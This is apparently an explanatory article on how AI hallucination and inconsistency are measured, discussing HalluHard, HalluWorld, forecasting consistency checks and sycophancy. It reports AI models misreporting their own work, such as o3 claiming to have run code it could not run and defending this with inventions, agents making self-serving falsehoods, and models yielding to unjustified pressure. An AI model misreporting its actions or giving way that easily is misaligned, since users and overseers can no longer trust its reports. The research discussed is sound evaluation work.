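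A stricter rule for resolving conflicts between sources, such as letting peer-reviewed journals override preprints and blogs, would not necessarily have helped. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, November 2024), a peer-reviewed study of 250 patients with dark skin around the eyes, cited one of the fake preprints. Osmanovic Thunström says the article mentioned bixonimania as an emerging condition, and she believes this made chatbots more likely to treat it as real. Until the journal retracted the article in March 2026, an evaluator who followed the rule could have marked "bixonimania is a real condition" true.

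The preprint server withdrew the trial paper, credited to Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), on 10 April 2026, citing "fabricated and non-authentic content". An evaluator using today's record would mark Gemini's 2024 answer false, while one using the record from that time might not. Neither is mistaken, since the later record is the right one for judging whether the patient got correct information, and the earlier one for judging whether the chatbot handled its sources well.

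### Claims about what the model has done

The framework also applies to agents, systems that use a language model to operate other software. In Liu and colleagues' example, a user tells an agent to find and click the "Submit" button on a payment form. The reference is the page's document object model (DOM), the structured list of elements from which a browser builds the page. The DOM contains buttons labelled "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel", but none labelled "Submit". The agent tries to click a button with the identifier "submit-btn" and writes that it will now click the Submit button.

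The model's command is not a statement, but it presupposes that the Submit button exists. Liu and colleagues extract that presupposition as a claim and mark it false. The closed-world assumption is safe here because one of their rules is that the page has exactly the interactive elements listed in the DOM. Their policy is that the page overrides the instructions, so the claim is false even though the user mentioned a Submit button.

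The verdict is less clear if the agent clicks "Confirm Payment" and reports that it clicked the Submit button. The report is false if "Submit" refers to the button's label, but true if it refers to the button that submits the form, which is probably what the user meant.

An agent can fail without hallucinating. When it identifies both buttons correctly, Liu and colleagues classify choosing a poor sequence of steps as a planning error and ignoring the user's goal as an instruction-following error. They propose scoring the agent's claims, the validity of its actions and the success of the task separately. This is sensible, because an agent can complete a task and misreport how it did so.

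The natural reference for checking claims about past actions is a log. In an early and well-known example from April 2025, the research lab Transluce reported in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* that o3, an OpenAI model now several generations old, often claimed to have run Python code to get its answers. The model had no tool for running code, so the evaluators could tell the claim was false without a log. When questioned, it sometimes defended the claim with further inventions, including a laptop on which it had supposedly run the code outside ChatGPT.

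When an agent does have such tools, judging its claims depends on what the log records. If the log records every command and shows no test run, it contradicts "I ran the tests", but if the agent can also start programs that the log misses, the claim is only unsupported. Other claims may describe something that no log would show. "I double-checked the figures" might refer to a calculation, which would appear in the log, or only to generating more text.

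False reports continued after o3. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* draws on the AI Village, a project in which AI Digest gives each agent its own computer. After running 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours, the staff had seen many self-serving falsehoods on matters where the agents seemingly should have known better. They had not seen an agent write in its reasoning that it intended to lie and then do so. An evaluator can establish that such a report is false without determining whether the agent lied.

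### Who chooses the reference

One objection is that whoever chooses the reference also determines the verdict, as in the Sherlock Holmes case. A company could exploit this by testing its model against whichever source gives the lowest error rate, or by leaving the reference incomplete so that claims that would otherwise count as errors are labelled "unknown". The hallucination rate would then depend as much on the test as on the model.

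Liu and colleagues accept that the choices can be subjective, but they reply that evaluators already make them without saying so, and that the framework requires evaluators to declare them. When a developer announces that a technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%", readers could then find out what the figure measures. Among existing benchmarks, Liu and colleagues consider FavaBench relatively well specified because it logs what the model retrieved, but they find that HaluEval leaves some cases ambiguous.

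Declaring the reference lets other people repeat the test and see when two published rates are not comparable. It works best if evaluators declare their choices before they see the results, since otherwise they can try several references and declare the most flattering one. But a declaration doesn't make a bad reference suitable. If an evaluator openly adopted the bixonimania blog posts as the standard for medical advice, other people could reproduce every verdict, but the verdicts would be useless.

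The purpose of a question limits the choice of reference. If someone asks for a summary of an article, the article is the right reference even if it contains mistakes. But a person who asks why their eyelids are pink wants to know about their eyelids, and declaring a planted preprint to be the reference doesn't make it the right one. Many requests are less clear. A user who pastes in a passage about Holmes and asks where he lives could be testing reading comprehension or could believe that Holmes is real. A careful evaluator would leave that question out or accept both answers.

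## Measuring inconsistency with evidence

To compare a long answer with a chosen reference, a checker splits the answer into claims, looks for evidence on each one, judges each claim as supported, contradicted or undecided, and combines the verdicts into a score. A claim is undecided when the evidence found doesn't settle it. The reference may not cover the point, or the search may have missed the relevant passage.

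Suppose someone asks a model about the lighthouse at Harrow Point, an invented place. It replies: "The lighthouse, designed by Thomas Marsh, opened in 1871 and stands 31 metres tall. Its last keeper left in 1968, and the keeper's cottage is now a café." The checker compares this reply with the lighthouse's entry in a heritage register.

| Claim | What the register has | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas Marsh designed the lighthouse | Nothing about a designer | Undecided |
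| It opened in 1871 | Opened 1871 | Supported |
| It stands 31 metres tall | Height 31 m | Supported |
| Its last keeper left in 1968 | Last keeper left 1986 | Contradicted |
| The keeper's cottage is now a café | Nothing about the cottage | Undecided |

If only contradicted claims count as errors, the error rate is 1 in 5, or 20%. If undecided claims count too, it is 3 in 5, or 60%. Leaving undecided claims out of the calculation gives 1 in 3, or 33%. An evaluator who grades whole answers marks this answer as a hallucination.

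If an answer has s supported claims, c contradicted ones and u undecided ones, the lenient rate is c/(s + c + u) and the strict rate is (c + u)/(s + c + u). They differ by the share of undecided claims, so they converge as more evidence settles those claims. If the checker finds a newspaper article that confirms the café but names the designer as Thomas Reid, both rates become 40%. As long as the individual verdicts are right, the lenient and strict rates are the lowest and highest values that complete evidence could produce. If a benchmark publishes only one of them, readers can't tell how many claims its search left undecided.

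The evidence test corresponds to the lenient rate, because it requires a contradiction. The best-known scoring methods are closer to the strict one.

### FActScore and SAFE

Sewon Min and colleagues popularized this way of scoring in 2023 with FActScore, the share of an answer's claims that a knowledge source supports. The lighthouse answer would score 40%. They applied FActScore to biographies, with Wikipedia as the source. A true detail that Wikipedia omits lowers the score as much as a false one.

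SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), published the following year, replaced the fixed source with Google. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A model first rewrites the answer as self-contained claims, so that "stands 31 metres tall" becomes "The Harrow Point lighthouse stands 31 metres tall". It then runs five searches for each claim, basing each new query on the results so far, and decides whether the results support the claim.

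Those results are only snippets of web pages. Fan and colleagues point out that a true claim can fail because the passage supporting it is in a table or footnote that no snippet shows, and a false claim can pass because a snippet is ambiguous. They add that LongFact, the question set that came with SAFE, has become too easy. Its topics are so well documented that OpenAI's GPT-5 models got about 1% of claims wrong even without browsing the web.

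### HalluHard

Fan and colleagues built HalluHard to be harder. It has 950 opening questions, 250 each in law, research and medicine and 200 in programming. Most of the legal questions come from Magesh and colleagues' study of legal research tools. Half the research questions are about papers with more than 1,000 citations, and half are about obscure papers with 5 to 30. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources inline for factual claims.

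For each claim, the judge checks whether the cited source exists as described (the reference check) and whether that source supports the claim (the content check). A claim that fails either check is a hallucination. In one example, a model cites the paper that introduced SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and claims that the questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper is real, but it requires questions whose answers do not change over time, so the claim passes the reference check and fails the content check.

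Unlike SAFE, HalluHard's judge can open whole web pages and PDFs. It runs up to five rounds of searches for each claim, stopping early if it has enough evidence, and selects up to about 1,500 words of the most relevant text. GPT-5-mini then judges the claim. If it cannot decide, the claim goes to a model that can browse the web by itself.

Under the instructions for judging legal claims, the reference check fails if any detail of the citation is wrong, including the page number. The content check fails if the source contradicts the claim, does not address it, or supports only part of it. Admissions of uncertainty do not count as hallucinations, and neither do claims whose sources the judge cannot open for technical reasons.

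HalluHard's figures are therefore comparable to the lighthouse answer's 60%, not its 20%. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that even top models "still produce incorrect information in nearly a third of all cases". The benchmark doesn't establish that, because some of the claims it counts may be true but badly cited.

Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the judge instead looks for packages and functions that do not exist, such as a `read_jsonl` function in the data library pandas. If it finds even one, it labels the whole answer a hallucination. Checking each function separately would produce false alarms, because a web search would not find functions defined in the answer itself.

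Fan and colleagues tested each model on all 200 programming questions. To save money, they used only 100 questions in each of the other three fields and judged five claims from each answer. The table gives hallucination rates for the two models they tested both with and without web search. GPT-5.2 was in its thinking mode, in which it generates reasoning before it answers.

| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with search |
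|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved Claude's average hallucination rate, but almost all of the improvement came from research and medicine. Claude's rate in programming rose slightly, and so did GPT-5.2's rate in law. The average combines shares of claims with shares of whole answers, so it is not the probability that a given claim is wrong. Both models were among the newest in the published results, but they date from late 2025 and have successors, so the difference between results with and without search is now more informative than the rates themselves.

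On research questions, search cut Claude's reference failures from 38.6% to 7.0% and its content failures from 83.9% to 29.5%. Every reference failure is also a content failure, because a source that doesn't exist can't support a claim. Subtracting reference failures from content failures leaves the claims that cite a real source that doesn't fully support them. Search cut these from 74% to 24% of Claude's claims that cited a real source. GPT-5.2 nearly always cited a real source when it had search, but its share fell only from 66% to 49%.

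Fan and colleagues suggest a reason for the difference. Claude cited more encyclopaedic sources, while GPT-5.2 more often cited research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results. Part of Claude's advantage may therefore come from choosing sources it could read, and that choice might not help a user who wants the original research.

Larger models hallucinated less. Without search, the average hallucination rate fell from 85.1% for GPT-5-nano, the smallest in its family, to 71.8% for the full GPT-5. Reasoning lowered the rate for some models, but more reasoning did not reliably lower it further. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% with a little, 33.5% with a medium amount and 25.7% with the most. Claude's rate stayed at about 45% at every setting. Rates rose over the three turns except in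 programming, partly because models repeated their own bad citations.

The hardest questions were about real but obscure things. In a separate test of 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues asked about paintings and papers they had invented, and about real ones that few people know. Models were more likely to decline to answer when the item was invented. Fan and colleagues suspect this is because the training data contains just enough about obscure items to make a guess worthwhile, but nothing about invented ones.

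### Errors in splitting and judging

How a checker splits an answer into claims changes the score. "Its last keeper left in 1968" implies that the lighthouse no longer has a keeper, which the register supports. If the checker counts that as a separate claim, the answer has six claims instead of five, and the strict rate falls from 60% to 50%.

Keeping claims long raises the measured inconsistency rate if every part must be right. Suppose a model gets each detail right 90% of the time, independently. A claim with three details then passes only 73% of the time. Two equally accurate models can therefore get different rates because one puts more detail into each cited sentence.

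HalluHard's extractor passes only claims with citations to the judge, so uncited false claims don't affect the hallucination rate. The extractor also skips hedged statements, which suits a definition that applies only to confident assertions.

The judge also makes mistakes. To measure them, Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students check more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions, which took about ten hours. The table shows how often the students agreed with each other and how often three automatic judges agreed with the verdicts the students settled on.

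| Comparison | Source exists as cited | Source supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge with the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| An OpenAI model with web search, with the students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE with the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |

The automatic judges are good at determining whether a source exists but worse at determining whether it supports a claim. HalluHard's judge did best at determining support, but it led SAFE by about seven claims, all from ten answers in one field. That is too few to be sure it is better, and the test is weak evidence of how either would do on legal opinions or medical guidelines.

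A judge's mistakes can distort the measured error rate considerably. If the judge is wrong about a fraction e of sound claims and the same fraction of unsound ones, and the true error rate is p, the measured rate will be p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e. HalluHard's judge disagreed with the students on about 12% of content verdicts. If e were 0.12, a model that made no content errors would appear to make them in 12% of its claims.

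On the same assumption, the true rate behind Claude's measured content failure rate of 29.5% with search would be about 23%. It would be about 17% if all the judge's mistakes were false alarms, and about 42% if they were all missed errors. Comparisons between models are more reliable than the rates themselves, provided the judge is equally accurate on each model. Its accuracy may differ if one model cites long papers and another cites encyclopaedias.

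### Answers that say little

A model can get a low error rate by leaving things out. If the lighthouse answer had been only "It opened in 1871", both the lenient and the strict rate would be zero. Martin Monperrus counts the false statements models make about him. In an extreme case, the model Qwen3-235B replied that there was no widely recognized figure by that name. He accepts this as correct, but it contains no biographical information.

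Fan and colleagues argue that judging a fixed number of claims from each answer reduces this problem. This stops long answers from dominating the average. But if one model makes five safe claims and another makes the same five plus fifteen riskier ones, the first will still tend to have the lower rate, because a random sample of the second model's claims will include some riskier ones.

A better remedy is to also measure recall, the share of what an answer should contain that it does contain. Nobody has a list of everything worth saying about a lighthouse, so F1@K, a measure introduced with SAFE, uses a target number of supported claims, K, instead. If an answer makes n claims and s of them are supported, precision P is s/n and recall R is s/K, capped at 1. The score is 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either precision or recall is low.

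With K = 4, the full lighthouse answer has a precision of 0.4 and a recall of 0.5, for a score of 0.44. The one-sentence answer has perfect precision and a recall of 0.25, for a score of 0.40. With K = 2, the short answer scores higher, at 0.67 to 0.57. The measure penalizes brevity, but someone has to set K by deciding how much a user wants to know, and that decision can change the ranking.

Plain accuracy has the opposite problem, because it counts declining to answer as a failure. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 30.6% on factual questions without search, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4%. Claude may have declined to answer many of the remaining 69.4% rather than answering them falsely. Other benchmarks, such as AA-Omniscience, score refusals separately.

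### Worlds with known answers

An evaluator can avoid claim splitting, web searches and fallible judges by inventing the world that the questions are about. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal et al., 2026) does this using the framework of reference worlds, views and conflict policies from the previous section. A program tracks the world's state, controls what the model sees of it, and computes the right answer. The model has to answer in a fixed format, so grading only requires comparing two short strings.

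HalluWorld has three kinds of world: gridworlds (839 questions), chess (350) and terminals (529). The gridworlds are small maps with rooms, doors and objects, and some have rules for how fire or water spreads. The chess questions start from puzzle positions. The program then plays 14 random legal moves to keep the model from relying on memorized games. In the terminal world, the model reads a log of 30,000 to 60,000 characters from an agent working on a software task.

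Perception questions ask about what the model can currently see. Memory questions require it to keep track of earlier observations, such as the moves that led to a chess position. Simulation questions ask what would happen next, such as which squares someone could still cross after a flood spreads. Liu and colleagues tested models ranging from GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows error rates for three of them, with GPT-5.5 and Claude in thinking mode.

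| World | Model | Perception | Memory | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworlds | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 5.9% | 25.3% |
| Gridworlds | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.7% | 3.8% | 25.2% |
| Gridworlds | GPT-4o | 10.0% | 17.2% | 29.0% |
| Chess | GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Chess | Claude Opus 4.6 | 22.7% | 2.1% | 48.0% |
| Chess | GPT-4o | 51.3% | 91.7% | 53.0% |
| Terminal | GPT-5.5 | 0.9% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
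| Terminal | Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.5% | 10.2% | 10.4% |
| Terminal | GPT-4o | 35.2% | 34.3% | 35.9% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the best models have almost solved perception but still struggle with memory and simulation. This is true of the gridworlds but less so of the other worlds. GPT-5.5 made almost no simulation errors in chess or the terminal, while Claude got more than a fifth of the chess perception questions wrong. Tasks in the same category are not equally hard in every world. Some chess perception questions, for example, ask whether one piece can capture another, which takes more than reading the board.

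Whether a failed simulation is a hallucination is also debatable. Fan and colleagues exclude faulty reasoning, such as concluding that 1 + 1 = 3, while HalluWorld includes any answer that is false in the reference world. Such an answer conflicts with the evidence, since the rules and the starting state determine what happens. But a fixed format gives the model little room to hedge, so an evaluator can't tell a confident error from a guess.

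The main advantage of an invented world is that the evaluator can change one thing at a time. In one gridworld level, Claude Opus 4.6 made errors on 28.4% of questions with no written explanation of the rules. When Liu and colleagues added a notice that accurately explained them, the rate rose to 42.0%. GPT-4o's error rate in the gridworlds was 6.8% when it received a list of objects and 13.6% when it received a map drawn in text characters. Thinking mode reduced Claude's perception errors from 3.7% to 1.7% but increased its simulation errors from 20.1% to 25.2%.

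The right answer to some questions is "cannot determine." GPT-5.5 got 0.1% of these wrong in the gridworlds but 23.1% in the terminal, where it had to recognize that a long, messy log did not contain enough evidence to answer. An agent that reports on its own work faces the same difficulty.

The terminal results need the most caution. GPT-5.4 wrote the questions from recorded changes to the files and also rated whether each one had a clear answer. Its mistakes could therefore have affected the answer key, even though the grading itself follows fixed rules. Models in thinking mode also had a limit of 16,384 tokens, while standard models had a limit of 256. The thinking models' overall error rates ranged from 5.9% to 21.0% and the standard models' from 26.3% to 56.5%, but some of that gap may come from the different token limits.

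## When a model contradicts itself, and when that is a fault

The self-consistency test needs no answer key, but it does need a rule about which of the model's statements to compare. Suppose a model says that the Harrow Point lighthouse opened in 1871. An evaluator could look for a conflicting statement in four places:

- *The same answer.* Two paragraphs later, the model mentions "the opening ceremony in 1874".
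- *Earlier turns.* The model gave the date as 1874 when the same user asked ten minutes ago.
- *Other conversations.* The model tells a different user that the lighthouse opened in 1874.
- *Answers to related questions.* The model says that the local railway opened in 1873 and that the lighthouse is newer than the railway.

The first two kinds of conflict show up in a single conversation, but the last does so only if the user asks the right questions. Even then, the model's earlier answers are in its context, and it may make the new answer consistent with them. Evaluators who want independent answers therefore ask each question in a new conversation.

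When a model contradicts something it said earlier in the same answer or conversation, the earlier statement was in its context, so it had the information it needed to avoid the conflict. The *Siren's Song* survey by Zhang and colleagues suggests that models do this when they lose track of the conversation or fail to pick out the relevant part of it. If a model contradicts what it said in a different conversation, it has not overlooked anything, because it had no access to that conversation. The conflict still shows that its answer is unstable, which matters to anyone relying on it.

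Some of the text a model produces does not count as its own statements. If a user asks for speeches on both sides of a debate, the speeches ought to contradict each other. Ideas that a model tries out and drops while reasoning towards an answer do not count either.

It can also be unclear whether two statements conflict. *RankJudge* (2026) describes a generator of flawed conversations for testing automatic judges. The self-contradictions in these conversations are meant to be subtle, not flat reversals. One example changes "primary factor" to "one of several factors". A primary factor can be one of several, so both statements can be true, and by the strict definition of contradiction the model has only changed its emphasis. A reader might still feel that the model has changed its position.

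### What a contradiction proves

When a model contradicts itself, at least one of the two statements is false, and both may be. The contradiction does not prove that the model was lying.

In *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2023) used this fact to look for errors in four models that are now obsolete, including ChatGPT and GPT-4. Each model wrote three encyclopaedia-style descriptions of each of 30 subjects. From every sentence, a small program extracted a subject, a relation and an object, such as "he", "was born" and "August 15, 1955". The researchers then gave the model the preceding text, the subject and the relation, but not the object, and asked it to write the sentence again. ChatGPT first wrote that the computer scientist William T. Freeman was born on 15 August 1955, and then that he was born in 1960. According to Wikipedia he was born in 1957,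 so both sentences were wrong.

Human annotators found that this procedure produced a contradiction for 15.7% of GPT-4's sentences, 17.7% of ChatGPT's and 22.9% of Vicuna-13B's, the weakest model. A reader would have seen far fewer, since the model wrote a second version of each sentence only because the researchers asked for it. The rates measure how easily the model could have written something incompatible at the same point, which is closer to comparing separate conversations than to finding contradictions within one answer.

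Both sentences were false in 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictions. A sentence picked at random from a contradictory pair was therefore false about 82% of the time, compared with the minimum of 50% that logic guarantees. The method also worked where the evidence test could not, since annotators were unable to settle the disputed point from Wikipedia or a web search for 35.2% of ChatGPT's contradictions. On a set of short questions, giving ChatGPT retrieved passages reduced the share of its answers with a detected contradiction from 18.2% to 12.7%.

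A contradiction doesn't show which statement is false, so Mündler and colleagues repaired the text by removing the disputed detail. This can delete a true claim. For example, ChatGPT called the PlayStation 4 the eighth generation of PlayStation consoles, then the fourth. The second answer is right, but the repair removed both and left only the console's release year, 2013.

### Checks that need no known answer

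A model's answers to different questions must also be logically consistent. If a model says a statement is true, it can't also say the statement's negation is true. Comparisons must be transitive, so a model that says Ann is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Cal can't say Cal is taller than Ann. The probabilities a model gives for an event and its negation must add up to 1.

Suppose a model puts the chance of a strike at a ferry company this year at 0.7. In a separate conversation, it puts the chance of no strike at 0.5. These add up to 1.2, so a trader could profit from the mistake whether or not there is a strike. If the model bet on these probabilities, it would pay 70p for a ticket worth £1 if there is a strike and 50p for a ticket worth £1 if there isn't. The trader would sell it both tickets for £1.20 and pay out exactly £1.

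Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this idea into a measure that works for many kinds of inconsistency. It is the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts in a particular kind of market, where the reward for a bet depends on the logarithm of the probabilities. For a forecast p of an event and a forecast q of its negation, the guaranteed profit is

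−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

With p = 0.7 and q = 0.5, the two square roots are 0.592 and 0.387, and the profit is about 0.043. Paleka and colleagues count a score of 0.01 or more as a failure, so the strike forecasts fail clearly. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 would score roughly 0.01. The measure is stricter near 0 and 1. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 miss a total of 1 by only 0.1, but they score about 0.057. This is reasonable, because they imply that the chance of the negation is either 1% or 11%, a large difference to anyone insuring against it.

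The trader's most profitable bets correspond to consistent forecasts of about 0.6 for a strike and 0.4 for no strike, a compromise between the model's two answers. The calculation uses no information about the ferry company, so it can't show that 0.6 is closer to the truth than 0.7 or 0.5.

Fluri and colleagues had tried simpler versions of these checks on GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. They counted a violation as strong if the forecasts missed the rule by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4 strongly violated the negation rule on 10.9% of question pairs, compared with 52.6% for GPT-3.5-turbo. But it strongly violated Bayes' rule, which links the chance of A given B to the chance of B given A, in 58.8% of cases. Repeating identical questions showed that randomness accounted for less than a fifth of the strong violations on paraphrased questions, so most of that inconsistency came from the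 wording.

Paleka and colleagues extended the checks to ten rules and tested whether consistent forecasters were also accurate. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The table shows five of the rules, with failure rates for o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, on questions from prediction websites. The last two columns show how strongly inconsistency correlated with forecasting error across the models tested, first on those questions and then on questions generated from news articles.

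| Rule | o1-mini failures | Correlation, prediction sites | Correlation, news |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrases get the same probability | 56% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 27% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 65% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 0.92 | 0.71 |

Accuracy correlated strongly with following the conditional probability rule on both sets of questions, but not with following the negation rule. On the news questions, models that broke the negation rule more tended to forecast slightly better. Paleka and colleagues tested few models, and they acknowledge that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, so even the strong correlations don't show that consistency improves forecasts.

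They also tested this directly by adjusting GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to make them more consistent. The adjusted forecasts did better on the rules used to adjust them, but did not reliably improve on other rules or in accuracy. A forecaster that gives every event a 50% chance passes the negation and paraphrase checks perfectly, but it is useless because it doesn't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

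Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, gave models a short case, such as a schedule of meetings with limits on room capacity. The models had to say whether each of roughly five related statements followed from the facts, contradicted them or was undetermined. A program then checked whether all the answers could be true together. Five open models got 74% to 80% of individual answers right when they answered directly, but only 46% to 56% of their sets of answers passed this check.

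Salla and colleagues present this gap as evidence of contradictions between answers. But the program also requires the answers to fit the facts of the case, so one wrong answer can fail a whole set even if it agrees with all the others. The result therefore measures both self-consistency and agreement with the evidence. The paper also states in one place that a program verified every label in the answer key and in another that the program checked a sample of 50 cases, so at least one of those claims is wrong.

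The method for removing contradictions uses the same program to find conflicting answers and then asks the model to revise them. For DeepSeek-R1, the share of answer sets that passed the program's check rose from 56% to 94%, while accuracy rose only from 80% to 85%. Many of the revised sets were therefore consistent but contained wrong answers.

### Good and bad reasons to change an answer

A model should change its answer when it gets new evidence or finds a mistake, but not merely because the user expresses doubt. The table applies this to the ferry crossing that the timetable gives as 55 minutes.

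| First answer | Passenger's reply | Second answer | Contradiction? | Good response? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 minutes | Pastes in the timetable | 55 minutes | Yes | Yes |
| 35 minutes | Pastes in the timetable | 35 minutes | No | No |
| 55 minutes | "Are you sure?" | 35 minutes | Yes | No |
| 55 minutes | "Are you sure?" | 55 minutes | No | Yes |
| "I don't know" | "I think it's 35" | "Yes, it's 35" | No | No |

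Counting contradictions gives the wrong verdict on the first, second and last rows. Ignoring withdrawn statements would excuse the correction in the first row, but it would also excuse the third row, because a model that gives way to pressure often withdraws its answer openly and apologizes. To tell these two cases apart, an evaluator has to look at what prompted the change.

A user's doubt carries some information, because people probably question wrong answers more often than right ones. Suppose a model's answer is 90% likely to be right, and users are twice as likely to question an answer if it is wrong. If a user questions it, the chance that it is right falls to 9/11, or about 82%. This drop is a reason for the model to check its work and perhaps to sound less certain, but not to switch to a different answer.

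Researchers call it *sycophancy* when a model gives way without justification. Measuring it fairly requires knowing both how often a model accepts proper corrections and how often it accepts improper ones. A model that never changes its answer would do perfectly on the second measure but fail completely on the first. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) examined both kinds of correction in four-turn conversations, some about questions with no solution. Some models resisted almost all corrections, including proper ones, while others were easy to manipulate with improper ones.

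*Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on three sets of clinical questions, spreading the possible answers over several turns instead of presenting them all at once. This made the models less accurate and less likely to abstain when the suggested answers were wrong. The average decline was as much as 30%, and it reached 65% in some models.

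They also looked at models that had first abstained. These models switched to correct and incorrect suggestions at nearly the same rate, which was as high as 50%. Such agreement doesn't help the user judge whether a suggestion is right. If a patient's guess has a 30% chance of being right, and the model is equally likely to accept a right guess or a wrong one, the guess still has a 30% chance of being right after the model agrees. The self-consistency test cannot detect this failure, because "I don't know" doesn't contradict any later answer.

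### Staying consistent with a mistake

A model can also go wrong by being too consistent. It generates each sentence to follow the text before it, including any mistakes in that text. Suppose someone asks whether 127 is prime, and the model's answer begins with "No". It will then likely give a reason, such as "because it is divisible by 7". Both the answer and the reason are false, but they agree with each other.

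Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, built three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then an explanation with at least one false claim. When asked about these claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%. The researchers conclude that the models had committed to an early mistake and then made further mistakes to justify it. The mistakes clearly weren't due only to missing knowledge, although checking a claim may also be easier than producing a true one. Newer models that reason before answering don't have to commit to an answer in the first word, so these percentages are mainly of historical interest.

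*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) offers an explanation based on associations learned in training. On this account, a false premise or a repeated wrong answer in the context strengthens the association between the context and the false output, so the model is more likely to produce that output again.

Errors also carry over between turns in more recent models. Fan and colleagues found that 3% to 20% of the false references in a model's first answer reappeared later, depending on the model. The models did not necessarily correct the rest, since the follow-up questions may have moved on to something else. Programming was the only field where hallucination rates fell over the three turns. Those conversations tended to start with building a whole program and narrow to fixing one function, which gave the models fewer opportunities to make things up.

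An error can also make the next claim in the same answer less reliable. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) divides the rate of unsupported claims after an unsupported claim by the rate after a supported one. This ratio rose from 1.28 to 2.85 as the models got larger. Part of this could be because some topics are hard throughout, so errors cluster without causing one another. Among answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, the ratio was lower, rising from 1.08 to 1.71.

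That comparison only reduces the problem, because an answer can move from an easy part of a topic to a hard one. The higher ratio also doesn't mean larger models make more errors. If unsupported claims follow supported ones 10% of the time, a ratio of 1.71 means they follow unsupported ones 17% of the time. A smaller model could have rates of 50% and 54%, a ratio of 1.08, and be much less reliable.

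### The preface paradox

These cases show that consistency can be harmful when a model has already made a mistake. David Makinson's *The Paradox of the Preface* (1965) raises the possibility that a reasonable speaker should sometimes be inconsistent even with no particular mistake in mind. In its example, an author has checked every statement in a book and believes each one, but knows that long books nearly always contain mistakes, so the preface says that this one does too. The preface and the statements in the book can't all be true, yet the author seems to have good reason to believe each of them.

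Suppose the book makes 300 claims, each with a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all 300 are right is 0.99 to the power 300, or about 5%. The statement in the preface therefore has about a 95% chance of being true. If a 95% chance is enough to justify asserting something, the author may assert all 301 statements while knowing that at least one is false.

Saying only that the book *may* contain mistakes would be consistent with every claim in it, but would understate what the author knows, since a mistake is almost certain. The author can't withdraw only the false claims without knowing which they are, and withdrawing every claim would remove about 297 true ones along with about three false ones.

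A better reply is that the author's probabilities are consistent even though the statements are not. The author can give each claim a 99% chance of being true, and the whole book a 5% chance, without breaking any of the rules that Paleka and colleagues test. The paradox therefore doesn't excuse a model that gives an event a 0.7 chance and its negation 0.5.

If n statements can't all be true, at least one is false whatever the facts are. Their chances of being false therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one statement has a chance of 1/n or more of being false. For 301 statements, 1/n is only about 0.3%, so a speaker can have good reason to be confident in each of them. For two statements it is 50%, so a model can't have good grounds for confidently asserting two statements that contradict each other, such as two birth years for the same person.

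## Detecting false answers by asking again

Most false answers don't contradict anything else in the surrounding text, so a detector that looks for contradictions needs more text to compare them with. The simplest way to get it is to ask the model the same question several times in separate conversations. The detector can then check whether the answers agree.

This method assumes that a model repeats what it has learned but varies its guesses. This is plausible because software samples each answer according to the probabilities the model assigns. If the training text contains thousands of statements that Paris is the capital of France, the model gives "Paris" nearly all the probability, and twenty samples will all contain it. If the year the Harrow Point lighthouse opened is missing from the training text, the model spreads the probability over many Victorian years, so the samples differ.

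The assumption that true answers repeat and false ones vary can fail in either direction. A model asked to name a novel by Agatha Christie may give ten different answers, all of them right. It may also make the same wrong guess every time, so that asking again doesn't expose the error. Temperature matters too, because near zero a model gives almost the same answer each time, even when it is guessing.

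### SelfCheckGPT

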